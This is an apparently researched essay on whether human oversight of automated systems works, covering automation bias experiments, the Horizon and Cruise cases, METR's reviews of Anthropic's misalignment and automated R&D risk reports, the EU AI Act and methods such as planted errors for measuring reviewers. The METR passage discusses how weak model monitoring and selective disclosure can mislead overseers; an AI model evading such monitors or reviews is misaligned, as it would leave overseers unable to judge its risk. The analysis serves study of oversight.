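Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people in a flight simulation checked an automated aid more, and showed less automation bias, when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students performed a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors,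 but this difference disappeared among those held accountable for their performance.

Experienced operators have been harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable caused the difference, because conscientious pilots might be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

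In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, 93 participants, mostly psychology students, twice chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that had misjudged three of them. One group read that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group felt more responsible than the control group but did not check significantly more.

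Participants in another group read that similar systems make errors and that they should verify the dashboard's assessments. In the first task, they opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the control group. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

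Kupfer and colleagues' explanation draws on earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they made a decision, but not when they were accountable for how it turned out. This distinction does not fully explain their result, because their participants expected to explain their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in experiments generally expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt accountable too.

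On balance, the evidence favours telling operators before they decide that they will be held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions and the care they take. Blaming them solely because the outcome was bad gives them a reason to choose whichever answer is easier to defend. A supervisor who criticises a skipped check equally whether the operator followed or overrode the AI does not widen the gap between *A* and *B* in the threshold. Asking for reasons only when staff disagree with the AI makes every override harder and agreement the easy option.

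### The moral crumple zone

Accountability cannot make operators catch errors they have no realistic way to notice. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined that term for cases where people blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

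One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators inferred from another reading that there was plenty. They therefore shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make serious mistakes, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

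Certification can create the same pattern. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as people often do when they take over in an emergency at short notice, only the pilot is at fault under the official rules. Elish applies this argument to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

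Operators in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver should have been watching the road, but Uber had chosen the software and had given the driver the job of monitoring it, which people are known to do badly.

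Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents during the 1980s. The blame went mainly to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to know about the fault, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had spent months tracing it to the software. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for an explanation before the investigation is complete. A few chosen cases cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish discusses public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

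The juror experiments do not directly test Elish's idea, because participants could blame only the radiologist. Jurors might divide the blame differently in a trial that also named the hospital and the AI's developer. If operators are blamed, overseers may conclude that the system is sound and the staff need more training, which would leave the system's fault in place for the next operator.

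## When inside knowledge does not reach overseers

Some operators are blamed for a system's faults even after reporting them. Between 1999 and 2015, faulty accounting software led British courts to convict around 1,000 people who ran local post offices, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Many of them had told the Post Office that the software was wrong.

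An organisation that depends on outside confidence has an obvious motive to keep such reports to itself. Sociologists have also proposed an explanation of how these reports can fail to reach overseers even when nobody hides them.

### Decoupling and audit as ritual

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have to get their work done and also look like proper organisations of their kind. Funders and regulators expect a hospital to have certain committees and procedures, whether or not these help patients. Such arrangements bring legitimacy and money, but they often suit daily work badly because general rules don't fit particular cases. An organisation would work less efficiently if it enforced every rule, but would lose its standing if it dropped them. Organisations can avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure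 in place while the daily work goes on separately.

Decoupling is easier if managers don't inspect work closely. They leave judgement to professionals, count activities instead of results and turn inspection into a formality. Instead of checking, people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, which *Institutionalized Organizations* calls a "logic of confidence and good faith".

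An agency could publish a careful policy for human review of an AI system but give each caseworker 80 files a day, too many to review as the policy requires. This can happen without anyone intending the policy to fail. A manager who timed the reviews would have to slow the work down or admit that staff weren't following the policy, so managers may prefer not to time them. If an overseer then asks how many of the system's errors staff catch, the agency can truthfully reply that it doesn't know.

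Michael Power, an accounting professor, applied this idea to auditors. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can seldom examine much of the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own controls, checking, for example, whether it has a procedure and whether somebody signed the form. Organisations learn to produce the paperwork auditors need. The audit then reassures outsiders whether or not the work is good, which is why Power called audits rituals of verification. He also thought audits could do harm when staff took them too seriously and neglected whatever the auditors didn't measure.

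There is good evidence that decoupling happens. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares and didn't carry them out, and that investors rewarded the announcements anyway. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of later research, treats decoupling as one of the theory's main claims, along with the idea that organisations under similar pressures come to resemble each other. But decoupling isn't inevitable or permanent. Tim Hallett studied an American primary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had little effect on teaching before. Teaching came to follow the rules again, with a good deal of turmoil.

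Both theories are too easy to apply after the fact. A sceptic can call an audit that finds nothing a ritual, and can treat any fault that an audit does find as proof that the safeguards were for show. The theories are useful only if some evidence would count against them, such as:

- Practice changes soon after staff or auditors report a gap, and later measurements confirm the change.
- The organisation measures how well its safeguards work and publishes figures that embarrass it.
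- Overseers hear bad news from the organisation itself, before a journalist, a court case or another agency forces it out.
- Organisations with stronger formal safeguards make fewer errors than similar organisations with weaker ones.

Ordinary incompetence can also leave a gap between policy and practice. This may have happened in the British police forces whose investigators didn't know that a facial recognition match was only a lead. A gap that managers know about and could easily close, but leave open for years, is much better evidence of decoupling than one that nobody had noticed.

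The three cases compared here involve Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system; Cruise, a former robotaxi company; and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed the AI company Anthropic's risk reports.

| | Horizon | Cruise | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who doubted** | Subpostmasters, and later some lawyers and engineers | Employees who knew what the car had done | METR's reviewers |
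| **Who was confident** | Senior managers, prosecutors and courts | Company leaders, who were sure another driver had caused the crash | Anthropic, within limits that it stated |
| **What outsiders didn't get** | Records of software faults | The fact that the car had dragged a pedestrian | Examples, internal figures and some of the company's uncertainty |
| **How it came out** | Journalism and a lawsuit, over about a decade | Contact between government agencies, within two weeks | Reviews that Anthropic allowed METR to publish |

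### The Post Office and Horizon

Fujitsu built Horizon, software that contains no AI, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters. They were mostly self-employed and had to make good any money missing from their accounts. If Horizon showed a shortfall, they could not inspect the software to see why. Many rang a helpline, and some later recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office prosecuted many who couldn't explain a shortfall, in cases where it was also the investigator and the supposed victim.

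The subpostmasters' doubts were easy to dismiss because a thief would also blame the computer. Managers could point out that Horizon worked in nearly every branch, which may well have been true. But a system's general reliability is weak evidence in a disputed case if the event it reports is also rare. Suppose that, in a year, subpostmasters steal money in 20 of 10,000 branches and the software creates a false shortfall in 20 others. Horizon would be right about 99.8 per cent of branches, but half of the shortfalls it reported would be false.

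In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug in the Horizon accounting system that had caused errors in the accounts of dozens of branches. Their notes list the risks of telling people about the bug, including that branches might lose confidence in Horizon and that disclosure could affect court cases. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had failed to mention bugs he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters didn't learn of that advice until 2020.

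English law added to the problem. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, after the Law Commission concluded that it was impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants could challenge the presumption only with evidence of a fault, which was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. A court could refuse a request for those records as speculative because the defendant had no evidence of a fault. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024, but the presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice was asking for views on whether to change it.

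The Post Office did allow one outside investigation. In 2012 it hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, and it told them about two bugs that had affected 76 branches. It ended their contract in 2015, when they were becoming more critical. The full facts emerged only after 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely.

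The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) took evidence from 298 witnesses over 226 days of hearings and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior and other employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of how they were treated. Post Office chair Nigel Railton accepted in a statement (Post Office, 2025) that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

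Williams's wording covers two different failings. Managers who knew about the errors and let prosecutions continue were concealing them, which goes well beyond decoupling, while those who only should have known had perhaps avoided finding out, as Meyer and Rowan would predict. Volume 1 deals with compensation and the human impact, and the Inquiry heard evidence on what executives knew, and when, in a separate phase (*Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). The news site Post Office Scandal reported in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* that the rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

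On present evidence, each explanation probably applies to different people. A helpline worker who told callers that nobody else had a problem may have believed it. But good faith alone can't explain the actions of the people who considered how a known bug might affect court cases.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

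Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. According to the firm, staff planned to rely on a full video to show what had happened, but connection problems interfered at some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its suspension order of 24 October that the video it saw had ended at the first stop, and that it had learned of the later movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this.

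The written record is harder to dispute. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report such crashes, and Cruise's early reports left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors in California, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

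Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that the robotaxi had caused the crash. It did not find that leaders had set out to deceive. Cruise was paying the firm, so the company's admission to prosecutors deserves more weight than this finding. But the preoccupation is believable, and it suggests how people who feel they are defending the truth can give a false account. Cruise was right that another driver had started the accident, but it left out its own software's error, which any other car in the fleet could repeat. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

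Cruise fits the theory of decoupling less well than Horizon does, because Cruise staff used their reporting procedure rather than ignoring it, but filed an incomplete account. In both cases, the people who had doubts or, in Cruise's case, knew the facts were not responsible for telling overseers.

Overseers took about two decades to accept that Horizon had produced false shortfalls, but the Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the Cruise dragging in less than two weeks. Cruise was dealing with several agencies that talked to each other, and the video showed clearly what happened. Each subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts, and for years many didn't know that others were having the same trouble.

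### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by its own models, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

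Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

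The reasons for the risk rating matter as much as the rating itself. The rating may still hold for a more capable model if good safeguards keep the risk low, but if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the rating will stop being valid as those abilities improve, perhaps without any visible change in the safeguards. A legislator who heard only that outside experts agreed with Anthropic would probably mistake this for a judgment that the safeguards work.

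Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Careful readers can allow for missing detail by being less certain, but no reader of the public version could have corrected for omissions that made the monitoring look better than it did to people who had read everything.

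METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR said that none of its conclusions changed before publication.

In November METR published a second review, with far more access to internal data, of the section on whether AI is automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just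 under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public sentence matched the central estimate. But it left out the chance that the true figure was higher, which is what an overseer watching for a threshold most needs to know.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed by the tests set out for decoupling. Its report includes a section on its own limitations, and the company disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its automated filters for eleven months. In doing so it reported bad news about itself, though the gap also shows that a formal safeguard can look complete for most of a year when it isn't. Anthropic also invited reviewers who then criticised it in public. However, the private and public versions differed at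 least twice in a way that flattered the company. It isn't clear from the reviews how many of Anthropic's staff shared METR's doubts, so this case can't be used to determine whether operators' knowledge was failing to reach managers.

### The case for withholding

Keeping some information secret protects the public. A detailed account of what a monitoring system misses would help people evade it, just as details of DWP's fraud model might help fraudsters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything.

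Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic argues that the details METR saw could help other developers go faster. If faster development is dangerous, keeping those details secret benefits everyone. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which would be a reason to withhold the details even if there were no danger. An overseer can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction without seeing the redacted text.

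Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold evidence when the evidence consists of individual cases. Publishing the case files in which a benefits model made errors would expose claimants' personal information, and employees may speak less freely to an evaluator if managers and the press will read the transcript. An organisation can usually remove names or publish totals instead, although totals may not show which kinds of case the system gets wrong most often.

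Raw figures can also mislead. Brinsa reports that Anthropic staff, in informal polls, estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A newspaper could easily have reported this as AI research becoming 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

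This last argument is the weakest, because an organisation can publish a figure with an explanation of what it means. The polls became public along with METR's explanation. Anyone who is sure that their system works can also make this argument. The people who wanted to keep the branches from learning about Horizon's bugs might have thought that a subpostmaster who blamed a bug for a shortfall was misreading the evidence.

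### What confidential access leaves the public to rely on

Most of these objections apply to publication, and a reviewer with confidential access can see the evidence without publishing it. Anthropic has taken this approach. In October 2026 it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and it said that evaluators should share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. METR's two reviews support this arrangement, since no outsider could have found the difference between the private and public versions without such access.

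The public still has to decide how much to believe the reviewer. Suppose that people think there is an 80 per cent chance that a system's risk is low, and then hear that a reviewer agrees. How much more confident they should become depends on how often the reviewer would say so if the risk were high:

| Hypothetical reviewer | Demanding | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the risk is low | 95% | 99% |
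| Agrees when the risk is high | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that the risk is low once the reviewer has agreed | 93% | 81% |

A demanding reviewer's agreement is worth much more than a lenient reviewer's, which is worth almost nothing, though both may publish the same conclusion. Even a demanding reviewer's agreement is worth little if the company's tests would give the same results whether the risk was high or low, because no reader could tell the difference from those results. METR came close to reporting this problem when it doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

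A reviewer's record helps show whether it simply approves what it is sent, and METR has criticized an earlier Anthropic report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a report from February 2026, METR wrote that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees.

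The published criticisms are a fair reply to any suggestion that METR says whatever Anthropic wants, but they don't address the point about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The Post Office, by contrast, ended Second Sight's contract.

Legislators are in much the same position as the public. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A week later Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others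 to verify METR's work", she wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Her letter did not offer a confidential briefing instead.

The committee therefore has METR's conclusion but can't check how well the evidence supports it. This matters more than usual because the evidence was ambiguous, and another team could reasonably have reached a different conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Its team was not unanimous, and it said that a rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one would not have been surprising.

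Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust them to judge hard scientific questions correctly. Publishing the evidence lets outside scientists, who gain less from fast development than company staff, form their own view. It also shows which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra concedes that some redaction is unavoidable.

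METR's November terms partly addressed this problem. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't see the missing information, but they know where it is missing, so a committee can make a specific request for it.

The October terms were weaker, because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It didn't, and METR expects different terms in future. But a veto right affects what the public can infer even from published reviews. If a company commissioned five honest reviews and vetoed the two critical ones, the public would see only three endorsements. Announcing each review before it starts would at least reveal that two were missing.

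## Rules and measurements that let outsiders check the operators

METR could read Anthropic's internal risk report because Anthropic allowed it to. Most overseers are not given such access, so they need evidence that an organisation is obliged to produce. A law can require documents, but somebody also has to measure what operators do when the system is wrong.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The most detailed rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and AI in some products, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it and is usually the operators' employer.

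Three articles cover human review:

- **Article 14** requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers also have to monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.
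- **Article 27** requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who could be harmed, how human oversight will work and what they will do if something goes wrong. This applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI for hiring are exempt.

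Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition on CCTV images. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But the rule does not apply to police, migration or border work where this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and the police are among the main users.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, a warning about it made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices.

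The Act also gives limited practical guidance, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). They worked with a bank on questions for companies that build hiring tools on another firm's language model. Such a company may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, and the recruiter who buys the tool may then struggle to oversee it. Even a well-trained reviewer might have no way to learn which CVs the model tends to misread.

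### Dates and exemptions

None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. For AI in products that EU safety law covers, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national regulators.

The wording of Articles 14 and 26 has not changed, but a related duty is now weaker. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

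Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old hiring tool without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act does not cover the DWP's fraud model or British police searches, because the UK has left the EU.

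### What outsiders will be able to see

| Duty | What it produces | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | Technical file and instructions | Regulators see both; deployers see the instructions |
| Assign competent staff | No specific document | – |
| Keep logs | A record of how the system ran | The deployer, and regulators on request |
| Tell people about the system | A notice | Decision subjects |
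| Assess the impact on rights | A description of risks and planned oversight | Regulators; the public can see a summary from most public bodies, but not from police, migration or border authorities |
| Report on retrospective facial recognition by police | A note in each case file and an annual report | Regulators |

The last duty would help with a problem inspectors found in Britain, where police did not always record their searches. Equality bodies and similar authorities can also obtain documents through the regulator, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

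None of these duties explicitly requires anyone to count how many of a system's errors the staff catch. A deployer could describe its human review accurately, appoint qualified people and keep every log, and still neither it nor the regulator would know whether the review works.

The rights assessment is particularly likely to become a formality. The EU's AI Office has to write a questionnaire for it, with an automated tool, and deployers can reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This saves small organisations a lot of work but makes it easier to produce the sort of paperwork Michael Power warned about.

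The European Commission must still issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after selling them. Either document could improve the evidence by recommending measurements of how often operators catch errors.

### Why an override rate misleads

Organisations can calculate an override rate cheaply from their logs, but it does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose that an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and that staff override 20 outputs:

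| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 20 | 0 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 40 |

The careless team has doubled the number of errors, even though both teams override what looks like the ideal number of outputs, exactly as many as the system gets wrong.

If the system makes *E* errors, staff override *k* outputs, and *x* of those overrides correct an error, the number of wrong final decisions is

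*E* + *k* − 2*x*.

The staff miss *E* − *x* errors and introduce *k* − *x* new ones, so an overseer who knows *E* and *k* still needs *x* to count the wrong final decisions. The override rate is useful once somebody has measured the share of errors that staff catch. If a test shows that they catch 80 per cent, *x* is about 16 in this example, and about 8 final decisions are wrong.

### Second readings and time per decision

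One way to estimate *x* is to have another person judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first person's decision. Two independent judgments of each case can also suggest how many errors both people missed. Suppose the first person finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 of the same ones. The second person has caught two-thirds of the errors the first person found. If the second person catches two-thirds of all errors, there are about 15 in total. Together they have found 14, so both have missed about one.

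This assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average for the other to spot. But some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so the true total is probably higher. Two police officers who compare the same pair of lookalikes may well make the same mistake. Second readings also take a lot of time when errors are rare. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an auditor would have to reread about 10,000 cases to see ten errors.

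Time per decision is easy to record and is most useful for finding decisions made too quickly for a real review. A caseworker who takes ten seconds to approve a file that takes four minutes to read has not read it. Longer times don't prove that a review was careful, since a six-minute decision may include five minutes on the phone about something else. Some cases need only a glance, so auditors should look for implausibly short times on difficult files as well as at the average.

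### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports can measure more directly how well screeners check bags. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if anything looks suspicious, immediately learn whether the software added the threat, and then examine the bag again without the added image.

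EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few planted threats. The UK also regulates the use of threat images for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page from QinetiQ, a defence technology company that supports the British scheme.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. They wanted to know whether a screener's score reflected skill or luck, because some images are much harder than others. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners, by splitting each screener's results in half and checking how well the halves agreed. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a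 first impression, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener.

Reliability rises with the number of images, but more and more slowly. If a score has reliability *r*, a score based on *n* times as many images has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Starting from 0.7, doubling the number of images raises reliability to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times as many. The airport's results followed this formula closely:

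| | First half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Images per screener for a reliability of 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| Images per screener for a reliability of 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| Screeners who saw too few images for 0.8 | 25% | 82% |

The scores became less useful for telling screeners apart because most screeners were finding nearly all the planted threats. They may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the images. By the end, a manager who sent low scorers for training would often have been choosing people who had just been unlucky.

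Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items. Those with higher scores on planted images did better, and a screener one standard deviation above the average would find about 85 per cent. This is good evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners find real items. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would stop 90 per cent of attackers.

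One reason is that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34 per cent of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of threats added to loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent of those added to bags. Airports could avoid many of them by choosing the images more carefully.

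Planted threats can also show when screeners get worse at checking. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload found 2 per cent fewer threats after ten minutes, and their detection then declined faster as the shift went on. Airports could use such results to set shift lengths, which would probably help more than telling tired screeners to concentrate.

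### Planting errors in AI outputs

The airport's X-ray machines did not have automated explosive detection, so Buser and colleagues measured how well people search, not how readily they defer to AI. The method should transfer to AI better than the numbers do. An agency could use it as follows:

1. Collect old cases for which the right answer is known.
2. Attach a wrong AI recommendation to some of them and a right one to others.
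3. Mix them into the operators' normal queue.
4. Record each decision, stop it from taking effect, and tell the operator that it was a test.

The test must include cases where the recommendation is right, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The airport data could not reliably show such over-rejection, because screeners also stop bags for harmless reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the system could not count false alarms properly as a result.

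Planted errors are most useful when real ones are rare. An auditor who would have to reread 10,000 cases to find ten real errors could instead plant 100 and have a result within weeks. If staff caught 80 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 71 and 87 per cent. An overseer can judge the organisation by pooling everyone's results, which requires only a few planted errors per person, but ranking individual caseworkers would require far more for each.

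When errors are planted to test staff, the detection rate depends on the kind of error. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers were far better at spotting misspelt numbers than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A company that planted only the easy kind could publish a high detection rate even if its staff missed most of the errors that matter. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, preferably by copying ones the system has made.

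Staff may also check more carefully because they know about the tests. This matters less if the tests never stop, because real cases then get the extra care too. But a one-week audit could greatly overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners may also relax after the system confirms that a bag contains no planted threat, so airports still need covert tests.

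Each measure has its own weaknesses:

| Measure | How an organisation could game it | Main limit even if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Tell staff to override a fixed share of outputs | Mixes good and bad overrides |
| Time per decision | Let staff leave files open | A slow decision can still be careless |
| Second reading | Let the second reader see the first answer | Expensive when errors are rare |
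| Planted errors | Use easy errors or warn staff | Tests may not resemble real errors |

Planting also does not work where nobody checks the cases, as with the advances that DWP approves automatically. To find fraud among those, somebody would have to investigate a random sample.

### Proof before deployment

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to show that human oversight works and then win public approval before adopting an algorithm. It could not adopt an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with good oversight. The AI Act's rights assessment resembles the first step, but a deployer only has to describe its oversight and notify the regulator, without proving that the oversight works or waiting for permission.

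Requiring proof is reasonable because reviewers often fail in experiments. It would also make agencies discover problems while they can still easily change their minds. There are three practical difficulties.

Testing whether human review reduces errors can require thousands of cases. An agency would need about 3,200 cases with review and 3,200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that review reduces errors from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. To confirm a fall from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, it would need about 35,000 of each. Comparing the AI's output with the final decision on the same cases would reduce these numbers, as would planting errors, but a small council could still struggle to find enough cases. Several councils with the same software could share a test if their staff and workloads were similar.

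Delay also has a downside. If caseworkers alone are wrong 15 per cent of the time, and would be wrong 10 per cent of the time with AI, postponing the system for 100,000 decisions means 5,000 more errors. Agencies rarely have to prove that their existing methods work, so Green's rule could keep a bad human process in place when a better alternative exists. A limited trial, with an independent check of each adverse decision, would cause less delay.

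Evidence gathered before deployment goes out of date. Staff may check less after months of correct outputs, and a software update can change which errors the system makes. Approval should therefore lapse if later monitoring shows worse results.

Public approval is harder to defend as a test of quality. Waldman and Martin's participants gave a lot of credit to a professional they knew almost nothing about, and voters might do the same. An agency could then answer its critics by pointing to the vote. But voters and elected representatives are better placed than statisticians to decide whether the state should predict parole violations or benefit fraud at all. It would make sense for independent experts to judge whether the oversight works and publish their results before an elected body decides whether to allow the system.

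### "Meaningful human control" in the armed forces

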